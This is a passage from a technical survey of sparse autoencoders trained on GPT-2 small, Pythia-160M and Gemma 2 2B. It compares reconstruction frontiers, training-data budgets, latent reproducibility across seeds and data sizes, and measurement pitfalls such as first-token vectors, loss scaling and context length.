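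Wider dictionaries improved loss recovered and the language model's descriptions of latents, in line with OpenAI's results on GPT-2 small. But they worsened feature absorption and, for most methods other than Matryoshka, spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest feature splitting as the cause. If a wide dictionary divides gender among many specific latents, each may be easy to describe, but deleting 20 of them removes only part of the concept. OpenAI scored latents one at a time, so its scores would not reflect this.

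However, the strongest example against the frontier does not carry over to the smaller model, Pythia-160M. The methods' reconstruction results followed the same trends there as on Gemma 2 2B, but Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage in spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues think that a model this small may not represent professions, demographics and spelling well enough for the test to work. If so, the test can't support either the frontier or the objection to it at this scale.

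The evidence from GPT-2-scale models therefore supports only limited use of the frontier to judge features. At equal width and L0, TopK SAEs have a better frontier than ReLU SAEs, along with better probe scores and explanations, and probably better control. A difference of 0.01 in variance explained, such as the one between TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small, is almost no evidence about which latents are better. Even a very large lead can't be trusted without other tests, as MP-SAE's duplicates show. None of these scores measures whether a second run would learn the same latents, which also depends on the amount of training data.

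### Equal error, different information

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 but preserve different information. Information here means what a newly trained linear classifier or regression could read from the activations. The proof uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For $N$ activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and a penalty $\rho$, the best ridge predictions for any set of labels $y$ are

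$$K_X\,y, \qquad K_X = X\big(X^{\top}X + N\rho I\big)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

Comparing $K_X$ with the same matrix for the reconstruction shows which labels have become harder or easier to predict.

A two-token example shows the effect. Let the activations be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with $\rho = 0.5$. Reconstruction A changes the first to $(0.5, 0)$ and leaves the second alone, while reconstruction B leaves the first alone and changes the second to $(0, 0.5)$. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per token. If the label is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, ridge regression predicts 0.5 for the first token from the original activations, 0.5 from B, and 0.2 from A. For the opposite label, A is the better reconstruction. Deshpande shows that such pairs exist for every positive $\rho$, and that even their average distortion over all labels can be equal.

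This proves only that the problem is possible. To test whether it matters in practice, Deshpande trained pairs of BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32 on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair used the ordinary reconstruction loss. The other's loss also penalized the difference between $K_X$ and its reconstructed version, with a weight chosen beforehand on shorter runs. Both started from the same weights and trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order.

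In three such pairs, the extra term reduced the distortion of linear predictions by 10.6 to 11.4% on new text. The normalised error fell by less than a third of a percent, and L0 was close to 31 with and without the term. On a plot of error against L0, the two SAEs in a pair would be almost impossible to tell apart.

The SAEs with the extra term preserved more of the information than the standard SAEs for about two thirds of random labels, and less for some of the others. On ordinary text, their effect on GPT-2 small's output passed a test for being no worse on average, but they did worse on the sentences with two names. In a separate pair of SAEs trained on a Pythia model, the extra term did not improve results when the classifier could use only a few latents.

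The 11% difference arguably appeared only because one loss function was designed to produce it. SAEs that are all trained on squared error may differ less in this respect, and as the error approaches zero, every reconstruction preserves the same information. The theorem also concerns classifiers newly trained on the reconstruction, whereas GPT-2 small's later layers have fixed weights. But the difference on the two-name sentences involves those fixed weights, and it appeared between SAEs with nearly the same error and L0. Anyone choosing an SAE to study a particular behaviour of GPT-2 small should therefore test it on that behaviour, even when the candidates' curves are indistinguishable.

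## How much training data the curves need: results up to 2026

Deshpande trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, Bloom trained each on 300 million, and Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU baselines on about 51 billion. These totals are not directly comparable because "training size" can refer to three different quantities.

The number of distinct tokens limits which features an SAE can learn. If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, a sample of 5 million may not contain it, and repeating the sample won't help. The number of tokens seen, counting repeats, determines how often each latent fires and therefore how often training adjusts it. The number of optimiser steps (weight updates) limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. With Adam, the optimiser Gao and colleagues use, one step usually changes a weight by at most about the learning rate.

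OpenAI's ReLU baselines trained on 51 billion tokens, counting eight passes over the same text, in about 390,000 steps of 131,072 tokens each. Each SAE in the series from 768 to 98,304 latents trained on 300 million tokens in batches of 4,096, or about 73,000 steps. The baselines therefore trained on 170 times as many tokens but took only about five times as many steps.

### Tokens to convergence in GPT-2 small

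For TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as

$$T \propto n^{0.6}.$$

The number of training tokens needed grows roughly as the dictionary width to the power 0.6, so doubling the width takes about 52% more tokens, and a dictionary 128 times as wide needs about 18 times as many. For GPT-4 the exponent is about 0.65. Autoencoders trained on early layers of GPT-2 small need noticeably more tokens than those trained on later layers.

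At a fixed $k$, an average latent fires $kT/n$ times during training. If $T$ grows as $n^{0.6}$, this number falls as $n^{-0.4}$, so the average latent in a dictionary 128 times as wide fires about a seventh as often. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens on which each latent receives a training signal would approach zero. At some width, the number of tokens required must start to grow almost in proportion to the number of latents.

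The exponent is a rough estimate because Gao and colleagues averaged the fits over several values of $k$ and tried only a few learning rates, which affect how many tokens training needs. The learning rate may also explain much of the exponent. The highest usable learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the weights need about $\sqrt{n}$ times as many steps to move the same distance, which alone would give an exponent of 0.5. The batch size was mostly the same, so tokens and steps grew together, and we can't tell from the law whether wide SAEs need more text or just more updates.

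The widest and narrowest SAEs in the 300-million-token series were trained on the same number of tokens, but the widest should have had about 18 times as many.

### Pythia-160M with 1% to 100% of the data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of FineWeb, treating the largest amount as the reference. They did not test GPT-2 small. Their three language models were Pythia-160M, where they used the residual stream at layer 6, and the much larger Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B.

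They streamed text through the language model, collected the activations in a buffer and kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of them. They trained on the selected activations once, then refilled the buffer using new text. At 1%, producing 5 million training activations still requires running the language model on about 500 million tokens, so the method reduces the compute needed to train the SAE but not to generate activations. The sample also comes from far more documents than 5 million consecutive tokens would cover, so training on only the first 5 million tokens could give worse results.

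The study covers four types of SAE (ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU), each with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, much like ProLU, and here are trained towards a target L0. The Matryoshka SAEs use the BatchTopK rule. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M with randomly selected activations. For ReLU, it includes only the weakest and strongest of the six penalties. Each cell gives the values for 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens.

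| SAE and setting | Width | Measured L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.012 | 16K | 1,208, 1,200, 1,181, 1,145 | 0.975, 0.980, 0.978, 0.969 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.060 | 16K | 179, 173, 170, 163 | 0.908, 0.913, 0.910, 0.910 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.012 | 65K | 1,861, 2,003, 2,013, 1,998 | 0.972, 0.976, 0.977, 0.967 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.060 | 65K | 449, 437, 430, 408 | 0.921, 0.928, 0.930, 0.919 |
| BatchTopK, k = 80 | 16K | 143, 138, 135, 125 | 0.946, 0.954, 0.953, 0.961 |
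| BatchTopK, k = 160 | 16K | 217, 212, 210, 205 | 0.950, 0.958, 0.966, 0.970 |
| BatchTopK, k = 80 | 65K | 352, 331, 316, 268 | 0.945, 0.961, 0.961, 0.961 |
| BatchTopK, k = 160 | 65K | 425, 394, 374, 362 | 0.952, 0.966, 0.965, 0.970 |
| Matryoshka, k = 80 | 16K | 133, 127, 121, 118 | 0.934, 0.952, 0.949, 0.951 |
| Matryoshka, k = 80 | 65K | 340, 331, 300, 279 | 0.948, 0.954, 0.954, 0.958 |
| JumpReLU, target 80 | 16K | 140, 142, 142, 138 | 0.946, 0.955, 0.957, 0.956 |
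| JumpReLU, target 80 | 65K | 297, 310, 315, 322 | 0.950, 0.958, 0.961, 0.963 |

More data changes the L0 of a ReLU SAE even when λ stays the same. With 16,384 latents, L0 falls by 5 to 11% between 5 and 500 million tokens at all six penalties, as we would expect if useless latents were still dying. With 65,536 latents, L0 falls by 9% at the strongest penalty but rises by 7% at the weakest, and most of that rise happens in the first 25 million tokens.

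Many of these ReLU SAEs are far from sparse. At five of the twelve combinations of width and penalty, L0 exceeds 768 at every budget, so the code contains more non-zero numbers than the activation it describes. 768 active latents are enough to reproduce any activation exactly, but the SAE with about 1,998 active latents still loses 3.3%, measured against the zero baseline. At the full budget, only two of the twelve have an L0 below 256, which is about where dense solutions begin to appear in GPT-2 small. The strongest penalties are therefore the most relevant to the curves in the earlier studies.

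### How quickly reconstruction settles

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAEs learn what they need for reconstruction early in training. The ReLU results at the strongest penalty support this. With 16,384 latents, loss recovered stays near 0.91 regardless of the amount of training data, and using 100 times more data mainly helps by reducing the number of latents used per token by 16.

For BatchTopK, loss recovered understates the benefit of more training data, a weakness of its zero baseline that Gao and colleagues describe. At $k = 160$ and 16,384 latents, loss recovered rises from 0.950 to 0.970 with more data, so the shortfall drops from 5% to 3%. Reconstructions from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens therefore increase the model's loss about 1.7 times as much as those from the SAE trained on more data, which also uses fewer latents.

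More data doesn't always help, even by this measure. At the weakest penalty, the 65,536-latent ReLU SAEs trained on 25 and 500 million tokens have almost the same L0, about 2,000, but the 25-million-token SAE recovers more of the loss (0.976 against 0.967). At this width, it scores higher than the reference at all six penalties. A ReLU SAE is trained to reduce squared error and the L1 norm, not the language model's loss, so longer training could improve its objective while making the model's predictions worse. Ghosh and colleagues don't report squared error, so we can't check this or compare their SAEs with the normalised MSE curves for GPT-2 small.

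Other scores on Pythia-160M change more than reconstruction does. In the automatic interpretability test, which scores a language model's descriptions of latents, the SAE trained on 500 million tokens does better than the one trained on 5 million in all 24 combinations of type, width and sparsity setting. Ghosh and colleagues found no such consistent trend across their models. Lower L0 might explain part of the improvement, because sparser latents tend to be easier to describe. But scores also improve for the wide JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 rises with more data.

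Feature absorption gets worse with more data in all twelve ReLU settings. With 65,536 latents and the strongest penalty, the score (where 1 means no absorption) falls from 0.517 to 0.288. Merging latents lowers the L1 penalty, so absorption may worsen with more data because an SAE needs many updates to learn these merges. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, and its absorption scores rise in some cases and fall in others.

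### Measured L0 above the nominal *k*

The BatchTopK SAEs with a nominal $k$ of 80 should have about 80 active latents per token, but on Pythia-160M the measured L0 is 125 to 143 with 16,384 latents and 268 to 352 with 65,536. Ghosh and colleagues list these values but do not explain them.

The excess depends much more on width than on $k$. At the full budget, the narrower SAEs have about 45 more active latents than intended at both $k = 80$ and $k = 160$, and the wider ones have about 190 to 200 more. By contrast, the measured L0 at $k = 80$ is within one latent of the nominal value at both widths on Gemma 2 2B, and is about 86 on Qwen3-8B.

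JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M also overshoot their target L0, by amounts similar to those for SAEs that choose their latents by rank. ReLU SAEs have no target L0, but their L0 also depends strongly on width. At the strongest sparsity penalty and full training budget, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raises L0 from 163 to 408 on Pythia-160M, compared with 84 to 107 on Gemma 2 2B.

Plotting these SAEs against nominal $k$ would put some of them in the wrong order. The 65,536-latent SAE with a nominal $k$ of 80 has 268 active latents, while the 16,384-latent one with a nominal $k$ of 160 has 205. If the two widths are compared at a nominal $k$ of 80, any improvement from the wider dictionary may just come from having twice as many active latents.

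### Testing whether two SAEs have the same latents

Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so a comparison must pair them up first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For encoder directions $w_j$ in one SAE and $w'_i$ in the other, it finds

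$$P_{\text{enc}} = \arg\max_{P}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(w_j,\,w'_{P(j)}\big),$$

where $P$ assigns each latent a different partner. A second, separate run pairs the dictionary directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both.

Paulo and Belrose first compared two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They shared 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap increased with training time and decreased with width and $k$.

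Ghosh and colleagues use the same test to compare each SAE trained on less data with the 500-million-token reference. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M and, in the last column, for the larger Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means the two pairings agree, regardless of their similarity.

| SAE | Tokens | Same partner | Shared at 0.3 | Shared at 0.5 | Shared at 0.7 | Gemma 2 2B, shared at 0.7 |
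|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5M | 73.9% | 47.8% | 29.8% | 23.5% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25M | 78.1% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 29.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50M | 79.9% | 65.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5M | 47.2% | 31.8% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25M | 64.9% | 55.8% | 28.8% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50M | 69.4% | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% | 28.9% |

Even the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens is related to the reference. About a third of its latents have a partner with similarity above 0.3, while random directions in 768 dimensions rarely reach 0.2. But under 2% pass the strict test, and only about 15% pass at 50 million tokens, although the two SAEs have similar reconstruction scores by then.

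Having the same partner is weak evidence of what a latent represents. In one Gemma 2 2B pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent trained on less data responds to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference responds to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents respond to comparative adjectives followed by words such as "than".

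The table does not include, for comparison, a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from different starting weights. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, only 42% of latents survived a change of seed. If the same is true here, 15% surviving a tenfold cut in data is less alarming than it looks. The 42% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a different part of the network, a different type of SAE and 16 times as much data.

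The starting weights may also have influenced the results. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. A shared start would make the dictionaries more alike, particularly if many latents died early. A latent that stopped training soon after the start would still closely resemble its counterpart, and the test would count it as shared. This might explain part of the ReLU SAEs' lead, because the BatchTopK SAEs had an auxiliary loss to keep latents alive, and Ghosh and colleagues don't report dead latents. However, Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK when the starting weights were different, so the lead need not be an artefact.

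### Why latents can differ when reconstruction does not

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when training on a random fraction of the data should give the same dictionary as training on all of it. They measure the distance between two sets of encoder directions after the best reordering,

$$d_E = \min_{P}\,\lVert \bar{E} - \bar{E}'P \rVert_F ,$$

where the columns of $\bar{E}$ and $\bar{E}'$ are the normalised directions, $P$ reorders them, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The same formula applies to dictionary directions. Both distances shrink to zero as the data grow, under four conditions:

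- Both SAEs have the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations.
- Training comes ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- Every dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss overall contains the same latents, apart from their order.

The last two conditions are doubtful for real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss, so two runs can reach different optima even on identical data. More data alone would not make them agree. The theorem therefore mainly helps to locate the problem, and it doesn't estimate how much data an SAE for Pythia-160M needs.

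Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more direct explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ and a different random seed. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This test is easier than the one above because it doesn't use the encoder and several latents may match the same partner.

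The average combines two main groups. Many latents reappear in almost every SAE, a smaller number in almost none, and relatively few fall in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Unstable latents have a mean density of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. (The overall mean must be 64 / 16,384, or 0.39%.) Unstable latents respond more often than stable ones to word fragments and punctuation, and less often to phrases or broader meanings.

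Unstable latents also matter less for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower density. Removing the stable latents worsened the variance explained and GPT-2 small's loss much more than removing the unstable ones, which hardly changed either. An SAE can therefore approach its final error while many latents still depend on chance.

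Together, the unstable latents occupy a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and this part is largely the same in every SAE, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs divide this region differently, much as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. If the 5- and 500-million-token SAEs on Pythia-160M also differ mainly in this way, they could produce similar reconstructions from different latents. Nobody has checked whether the latents that change with the amount of training data are the same kind that change with the seed.

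Rarity is probably part of the reason, since a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 50 times in 5 million tokens and 5,000 times in 500 million. But it can't be the whole reason, because Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents on Pythia-160M fired more often than shared ones, even though the most frequent latents appeared in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one.

### Random or diverse activations

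A small training set might be more useful if its activations are chosen carefully. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. The resulting sample covers more of the activation space but no longer reflects how common each kind of activation is.

The method tends to select long vectors. On Pythia-160M, the average length of the selected activations was 24% above normal when Ghosh and colleagues kept 1% of the data, and 12% above when they kept 10%. Random selection didn't change the average length. An SAE trained on the diverse sample therefore minimises its error on a different population from the one used to evaluate it, so the theorem about matching dictionaries doesn't apply.

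At equal settings on Pythia-160M, diverse selection gives worse reconstruction than random selection, but also a lower L0. For 16,384-latent ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million activations at the strongest penalty, diverse selection gives an L0 of 149 and a loss recovered of 0.853, compared with 179 and 0.908 for random selection. At a weaker penalty (λ = 0.040), the diverse SAE has an L0 of 213 and still recovers only 0.893, so random selection is also better at equal sparsity with this amount of data.

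At 50 million tokens, the difference in recovered loss between diverse and random selection nearly disappears at equal L0. A 16,384-latent BatchTopK SAE trained on diverse activations has an L0 of 175 and recovers 0.961 of the loss. Interpolating between the two SAEs trained on randomly selected activations gives about 0.960 at that L0.

SAEs trained on diverse activations scored higher on automatic interpretability in 79% of the matched comparisons across all models. Lower L0 probably accounts for some of this advantage, but not all. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million diverse activations scored 0.702, while one trained on random activations scored 0.690, even though the first had more active latents (525 versus 387). The score differences are small, and Ghosh and colleagues do not say how much the scores vary between seeds.

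### Fewer tokens or fewer steps

Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, so that only the amount of data changed, and that they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements contradict each other. At that batch size, 500 million activations are enough for about 244,000 steps, 50 million for 24,400 and 5 million for only 2,441. Running 244,000 steps on 5 million activations would mean using each one about 100 times or cutting the batch size to about 20.

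The number of steps may have been fixed only in the planned schedule, with the smaller runs ending when their activations ran out. The run on 5 million tokens would then have stopped after 2,441 steps, about halfway through the listed 5,000-step sparsity warm-up, during which the penalty rises to its full value. If the rise is linear, the run would have reached only about half the intended penalty. Among the full-budget ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents, L0 is 163 at a penalty of 0.060 and 346 at 0.030. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens at 0.060 has an L0 of 179, so it probably did reach close to the full penalty. Either the warm-up was shorter in the smaller runs or they had more steps than using each activation once allows.

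The meaning of the reproducibility results depends on whether the small runs took as many steps as the reference. If they took 100 times fewer, many of their latents may still have been changing when training stopped, and several passes over the same 5 million tokens might bring them closer to the reference. If the number of steps was equal, the missing latents would be better evidence that the SAE needs more distinct text. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increases with training time, but longer training in their experiments also meant more tokens, so their result doesn't separate the effect of more steps from that of more text.

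Three SAEs with the same starting weights could separate the effect of more data from that of more training steps: one trained once on 5 million tokens, one trained 100 times on the same 5 million, and one trained once on 500 million. A fourth, trained like the third but with different starting weights, would show how much agreement to expect when data and steps are equal.

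## Why published curves for GPT-2 small are hard to compare

Studies differ in training length and in other settings. The table covers the five studies that produced most of the curves for GPT-2 small.

| Setting | Bloom | Leask and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Mudide and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the residual stream | Before each of the 12 blocks | Layer 8 | Mostly layer 8, as the next attention layer receives it | Mostly layer 8 | Layer 9 |
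| Input normalisation | Not stated | Not stated | Element mean removed, length one | Not stated | Not in main text |
| Text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | Not stated | OpenWebText | FineWeb |
| Context length | 128 | Up to 128 | 64 | Not stated | 1,024 |
| Training tokens per SAE | 300 million | 300 million | Varies; 38 to 51 billion for baselines | 820 million | 500 million |
| Latents | 24,576 | 768 to 98,304 | 2,048 to about 2 million | 24,576; up to 196,608 for Switch | 3,072 to 12,288 |
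| How L0 is set | λ = 0.00008 | λ = 0.00008 | $k$ up to 512; λ for baselines | $k$ or a penalty, L0 from 8 to 128 | $k$ or a penalty, L0 near 32, 64 and 128 |
| Error measure | Variance explained | Raw MSE | Normalised MSE | Raw MSE, sometimes variance explained | Variance explained |
| Effect on the model's loss | Loss with reconstructions | Loss recovered, zeros and mean | Change in cross-entropy | Loss recovered, zeros | Not reported |
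| First token in the averages | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently included, with equal weight | Not stated | Not in main text |
| Dead latent | Silent for 5,000 steps | Not stated | Silent for 10 million tokens | Not stated | Never activated (main text) |

Smaller studies add more variety. Ayonrinde used layer 6 and Gerasimov and colleagues used layer 7.

### The same layer number can mean different places

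Bloom takes each vector just before a block of the network, so his layer 0 is the embeddings and his layer 8 comes after eight of the twelve blocks. Gao and colleagues describe their layer 8 as three quarters of the way through the network, which fits a vector taken after nine blocks. If that is where they take it, their layer 8 is the same place as Bloom's layer 9.

The change in unexplained variance from one layer to the next differs between studies. In Bloom's SAEs, it rises from 7.4% at layer 8 to 8.0% at layer 9, although L0 also rises from 65 to 71. Mudide and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ at several layers, and their unexplained variance rises from 1.1% at layer 8 to 2.7% at layer 10, an average increase of more than 50% per layer.

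### Units of squared error and of λ

A reader who checked Bloom's results noticed that they and Bloom had both averaged the squared error over the vector's elements instead of summing it. For GPT-2 small, this makes the reported error 768 times smaller.

The same reader found that Bloom had computed the variance without first subtracting the average activation. This makes the denominator too large, so the variance explained comes out too high. Bloom recalculated the two layers the reader had checked and got very similar results, so the effect was small here.

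The scaling of the loss matters more. Another reader quotes a line of Bloom's code that divides each token's squared error by the length $\ell$ of the centred activation. Together with the averaging over elements, this gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{768}\,\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\ell} + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

If we measure the activation and the latents in units of $\ell$, writing $x = \ell x'$ and $z = \ell z'$, this becomes

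$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\ell}{768}\Big(\lVert x'-\hat x'\rVert_2^2 + 768\,\lambda\,\lVert z'\rVert_1\Big).$$

Bloom's λ of 0.00008 is equivalent to about 0.061 when activations have length one and the error is summed. OpenAI's ReLU baselines used inputs of length one and penalties from 0.0017 to 0.017. OpenAI's weakest penalty is 21 times as large as Bloom's as printed, but after the conversion Bloom's is more than three times as large as OpenAI's strongest.

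This also casts doubt on Georg Lang's suggestion that L0 rises with depth in Bloom's SAEs because the effective penalty is weaker in later layers. If Bloom trained the released SAEs with the quoted line, the error and the L1 term both grow in proportion to $\ell$, so the rise in L0 must have another cause.

### One very long vector in every context

The first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others at most layers, so it can contribute over a hundred times as much as another token to the variance of raw activations. SAEs also reconstruct it unusually well, so including it adds a lot to the denominator of the normalised MSE and little to the numerator.

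The size of the effect depends on the context length. Let $c$ be the number of tokens in a context. Let $r$ be the distance of the first token's vector from the average of the other tokens, divided by the root-mean-square distance of those other tokens from their average. If the SAE reconstructs the first token perfectly, then

$$\text{normalised MSE (all tokens)} = \frac{\text{normalised MSE (without first tokens)}}{1 + r^2/c}.$$

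With $r = 10$, an SAE that has a normalised MSE of 0.10 on the other tokens has an overall normalised MSE of 0.091 in contexts of 1,024 tokens, 0.056 at 128 tokens and 0.039 at 64. The same SAE's overall error is less than half as large at 64 tokens as at 1,024 because first tokens are a larger share of the text in shorter contexts.

Either of two choices removes most of this effect. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length one, so a first token counts no more than any other. With raw activations, researchers can instead divide error by variance for each token and then average the ratios.

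The first token may explain a gap between two studies. Bloom's layer-8 ReLU SAE has an L0 of 65.5 and leaves 7.4% of the variance unexplained. That is nearly seven times as much as the 1.1% left by Mudide and colleagues' TopK SAE, which has the same number of latents, the same text source and an L0 of 64. TopK is the better method, but in Choi and colleagues' matched comparison at that L0, with 12,288 latents, ReLU leaves only about one and a half times as much unexplained as TopK. The difference in layer would, if anything, favour Bloom. Longer training may account for some of the remaining factor of about 4.5, but that is a lot to attribute to training on 820 million tokens instead of Bloom's 300 million.

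If Mudide and colleagues included first-token vectors at full length, while Bloom's calculation gave every token about equal weight, a factor of 4.5 in 128-token contexts would require $r$ to be about 21. This is consistent with vectors "more than ten times" as long.

Mudide and colleagues' results for MLP outputs fit this explanation. At layer 2, their TopK SAE explains 99.9% of the variance, compared with 78 to 88% at layers 4, 8 and 10, but it recovers only 88.8% of the loss. A Switch SAE at the same layer explains 99.8% of the variance but recovers only 70.1% of the loss. This could happen if a few enormous first-token vectors supplied nearly all the variance, because an SAE could then explain close to 100% of it while reconstructing the other tokens badly. The explanation is a guess, since neither paper describes how first tokens were treated.

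### Converting between loss baselines

Differences in how studies report the model's loss are easier to correct. Leask and colleagues report loss recovered against two baselines, one that replaces activations with their average and one that replaces them with zeros. For all eight SAEs in the fixed-penalty series, the shortfall from 100% is 1.4 to 1.5 times as large against the average as against zeros. The ratio is only about 1.2 for one of their SAEs on the much larger Gemma 2 2B, so the GPT-2 small figure can't be used for other models.

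The change in cross-entropy is a better common scale. Replacing the activations at layer 8 with zeros raises GPT-2 small's loss by about 8.0 nats, so each 1% of loss not recovered corresponds to about 0.08 nats. The table applies this conversion to three SAEs with 24,576 latents.

| SAE | L0 | Unexplained variance | Reported effect on loss | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-penalty series, ReLU | 42.9 | Not reported | 97.5% recovered | 0.20 |
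| Bloom, ReLU | 65.5 | 7.4% | 3.45, from about 3.3 | 0.15 |
| Mudide and colleagues, TopK | 64 | 1.1% | 99.4% recovered | 0.05 |

Bloom's SAE increases loss about three times as much as the TopK SAE does, and it leaves nearly seven times as much variance unexplained. We would expect the gap in loss to be smaller than the gap in variance if first tokens inflated the latter, although loss need not be proportional to squared error.

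These conversions are rough. Bloom gives the clean loss only as 3.3, so his increase could be from about 0.10 to 0.20 nats. He also says the losses in his table may come from a very small batch at the end of training, which could explain why layer 3 has a higher loss than any of the six layers after it. The conversion for the TopK SAE assumes that deleting the activation raised the loss by the same amount in both studies, although the activation's exact location in the model, the context length and the sample of text may have differed.

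### Longer contexts than the SAE was trained on

The most serious disagreement over Bloom's SAEs came from context length. A reader checked the dictionaries for layers 1 and 7 with separate evaluation code and found that L0 and the L1 norm matched Bloom's figures, but the language model's loss was much worse. Repeating the check on OpenWebText, Bloom's training text, improved the squared error but not the loss at layer 1.

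Logan Riggs traced the discrepancy to context length. Bloom had trained and evaluated on contexts of 128 tokens, while the reader's code used contexts of any length. Reconstructions were much worse beyond 128 tokens. When the reader limited contexts to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

The reader saw no such decline in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of Pythia-160M, probably because the two models represent position differently. GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding, so the residual stream at position 500 contains a vector that was absent from the training data of an SAE trained on 128 positions. Pythia instead encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers. The reader had also trained the dictionary on sequences of varying length, which could have helped.

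OpenAI's GPT-2 small SAEs should have the same problem, since Gao and colleagues trained them on contexts of only 64 tokens. In the 1,024-token contexts that Choi and colleagues used, 87.5% of tokens would be at positions that Bloom's SAEs were not trained on, and 94% at positions that OpenAI's were not trained on. Evaluating every SAE on the first 64 positions would avoid this, but it would test the SAEs of Choi and colleagues on only a small part of the positions they were trained on.

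Later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and Bloom noticed that the number of active latents sometimes rises over the course of a prompt. For a ReLU SAE, a longer context can therefore change both L0 and the error, the two axes of the plot.

### Placing two layer-8 SAEs on the same axes

Suppose we want to plot the fixed-penalty SAE with 24,576 latents next to an OpenAI TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$.

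Both studies count active latents per token, so the horizontal axis needs no conversion. The points would be at 42.9 and 32, which correspond to mean densities of 0.17% and 0.10%. OpenAI's dictionary is a third wider, which should lower its error by about 7% if error scales with width to the power −0.26.

The vertical axis is harder to compare. Leask and colleagues report an MSE of 1.33 without giving its units, but it is almost certainly an average over the 768 elements, which makes the total squared error about 1.33 × 768, or roughly 1,020. In Bloom's logs for the series, active latents have an average value of at least 3.3, and the squares of 43 such values sum to at least about 470. If the dictionary directions are nearly perpendicular, that sum approximates the squared length of the reconstruction, measured from the SAE's offset. If 1.33 were the total squared error, it would be less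 than 0.3% of that length squared. A ReLU SAE this sparse is very unlikely to be so accurate, given that Bloom's denser one leaves 7.4% unexplained.

To turn 1.33 into a normalised MSE, we need the variance of the activations, which the paper does not give. The published numbers allow only a wide range:

- The series' narrowest SAE has an MSE of 2.72. It surely does better than always predicting the average activation, so the variance per element is more than 2.72, and the normalised MSE of the wider SAE is below 0.49.
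- Bloom's earlier SAE of the same width uses more latents per token and has a normalised MSE of 0.074. The SAE in the series is sparser, so its error is probably higher than that, if the two are measured in the same way.

A range from 0.07 to 0.49 is too wide to plot because it covers most of the span of OpenAI's errors at an L0 of 128, about 0.06 to 0.3 across widths.

Even the exact variance would not put the two SAEs on the same scale. OpenAI's SAE reconstructs vectors of length one, and the error on the original vector is

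$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 = s^2\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the length that the normalisation removed. To average this over tokens, we need to know how large the error is on long and short vectors separately. That means running both SAEs on the same stored activations, which takes little compute.

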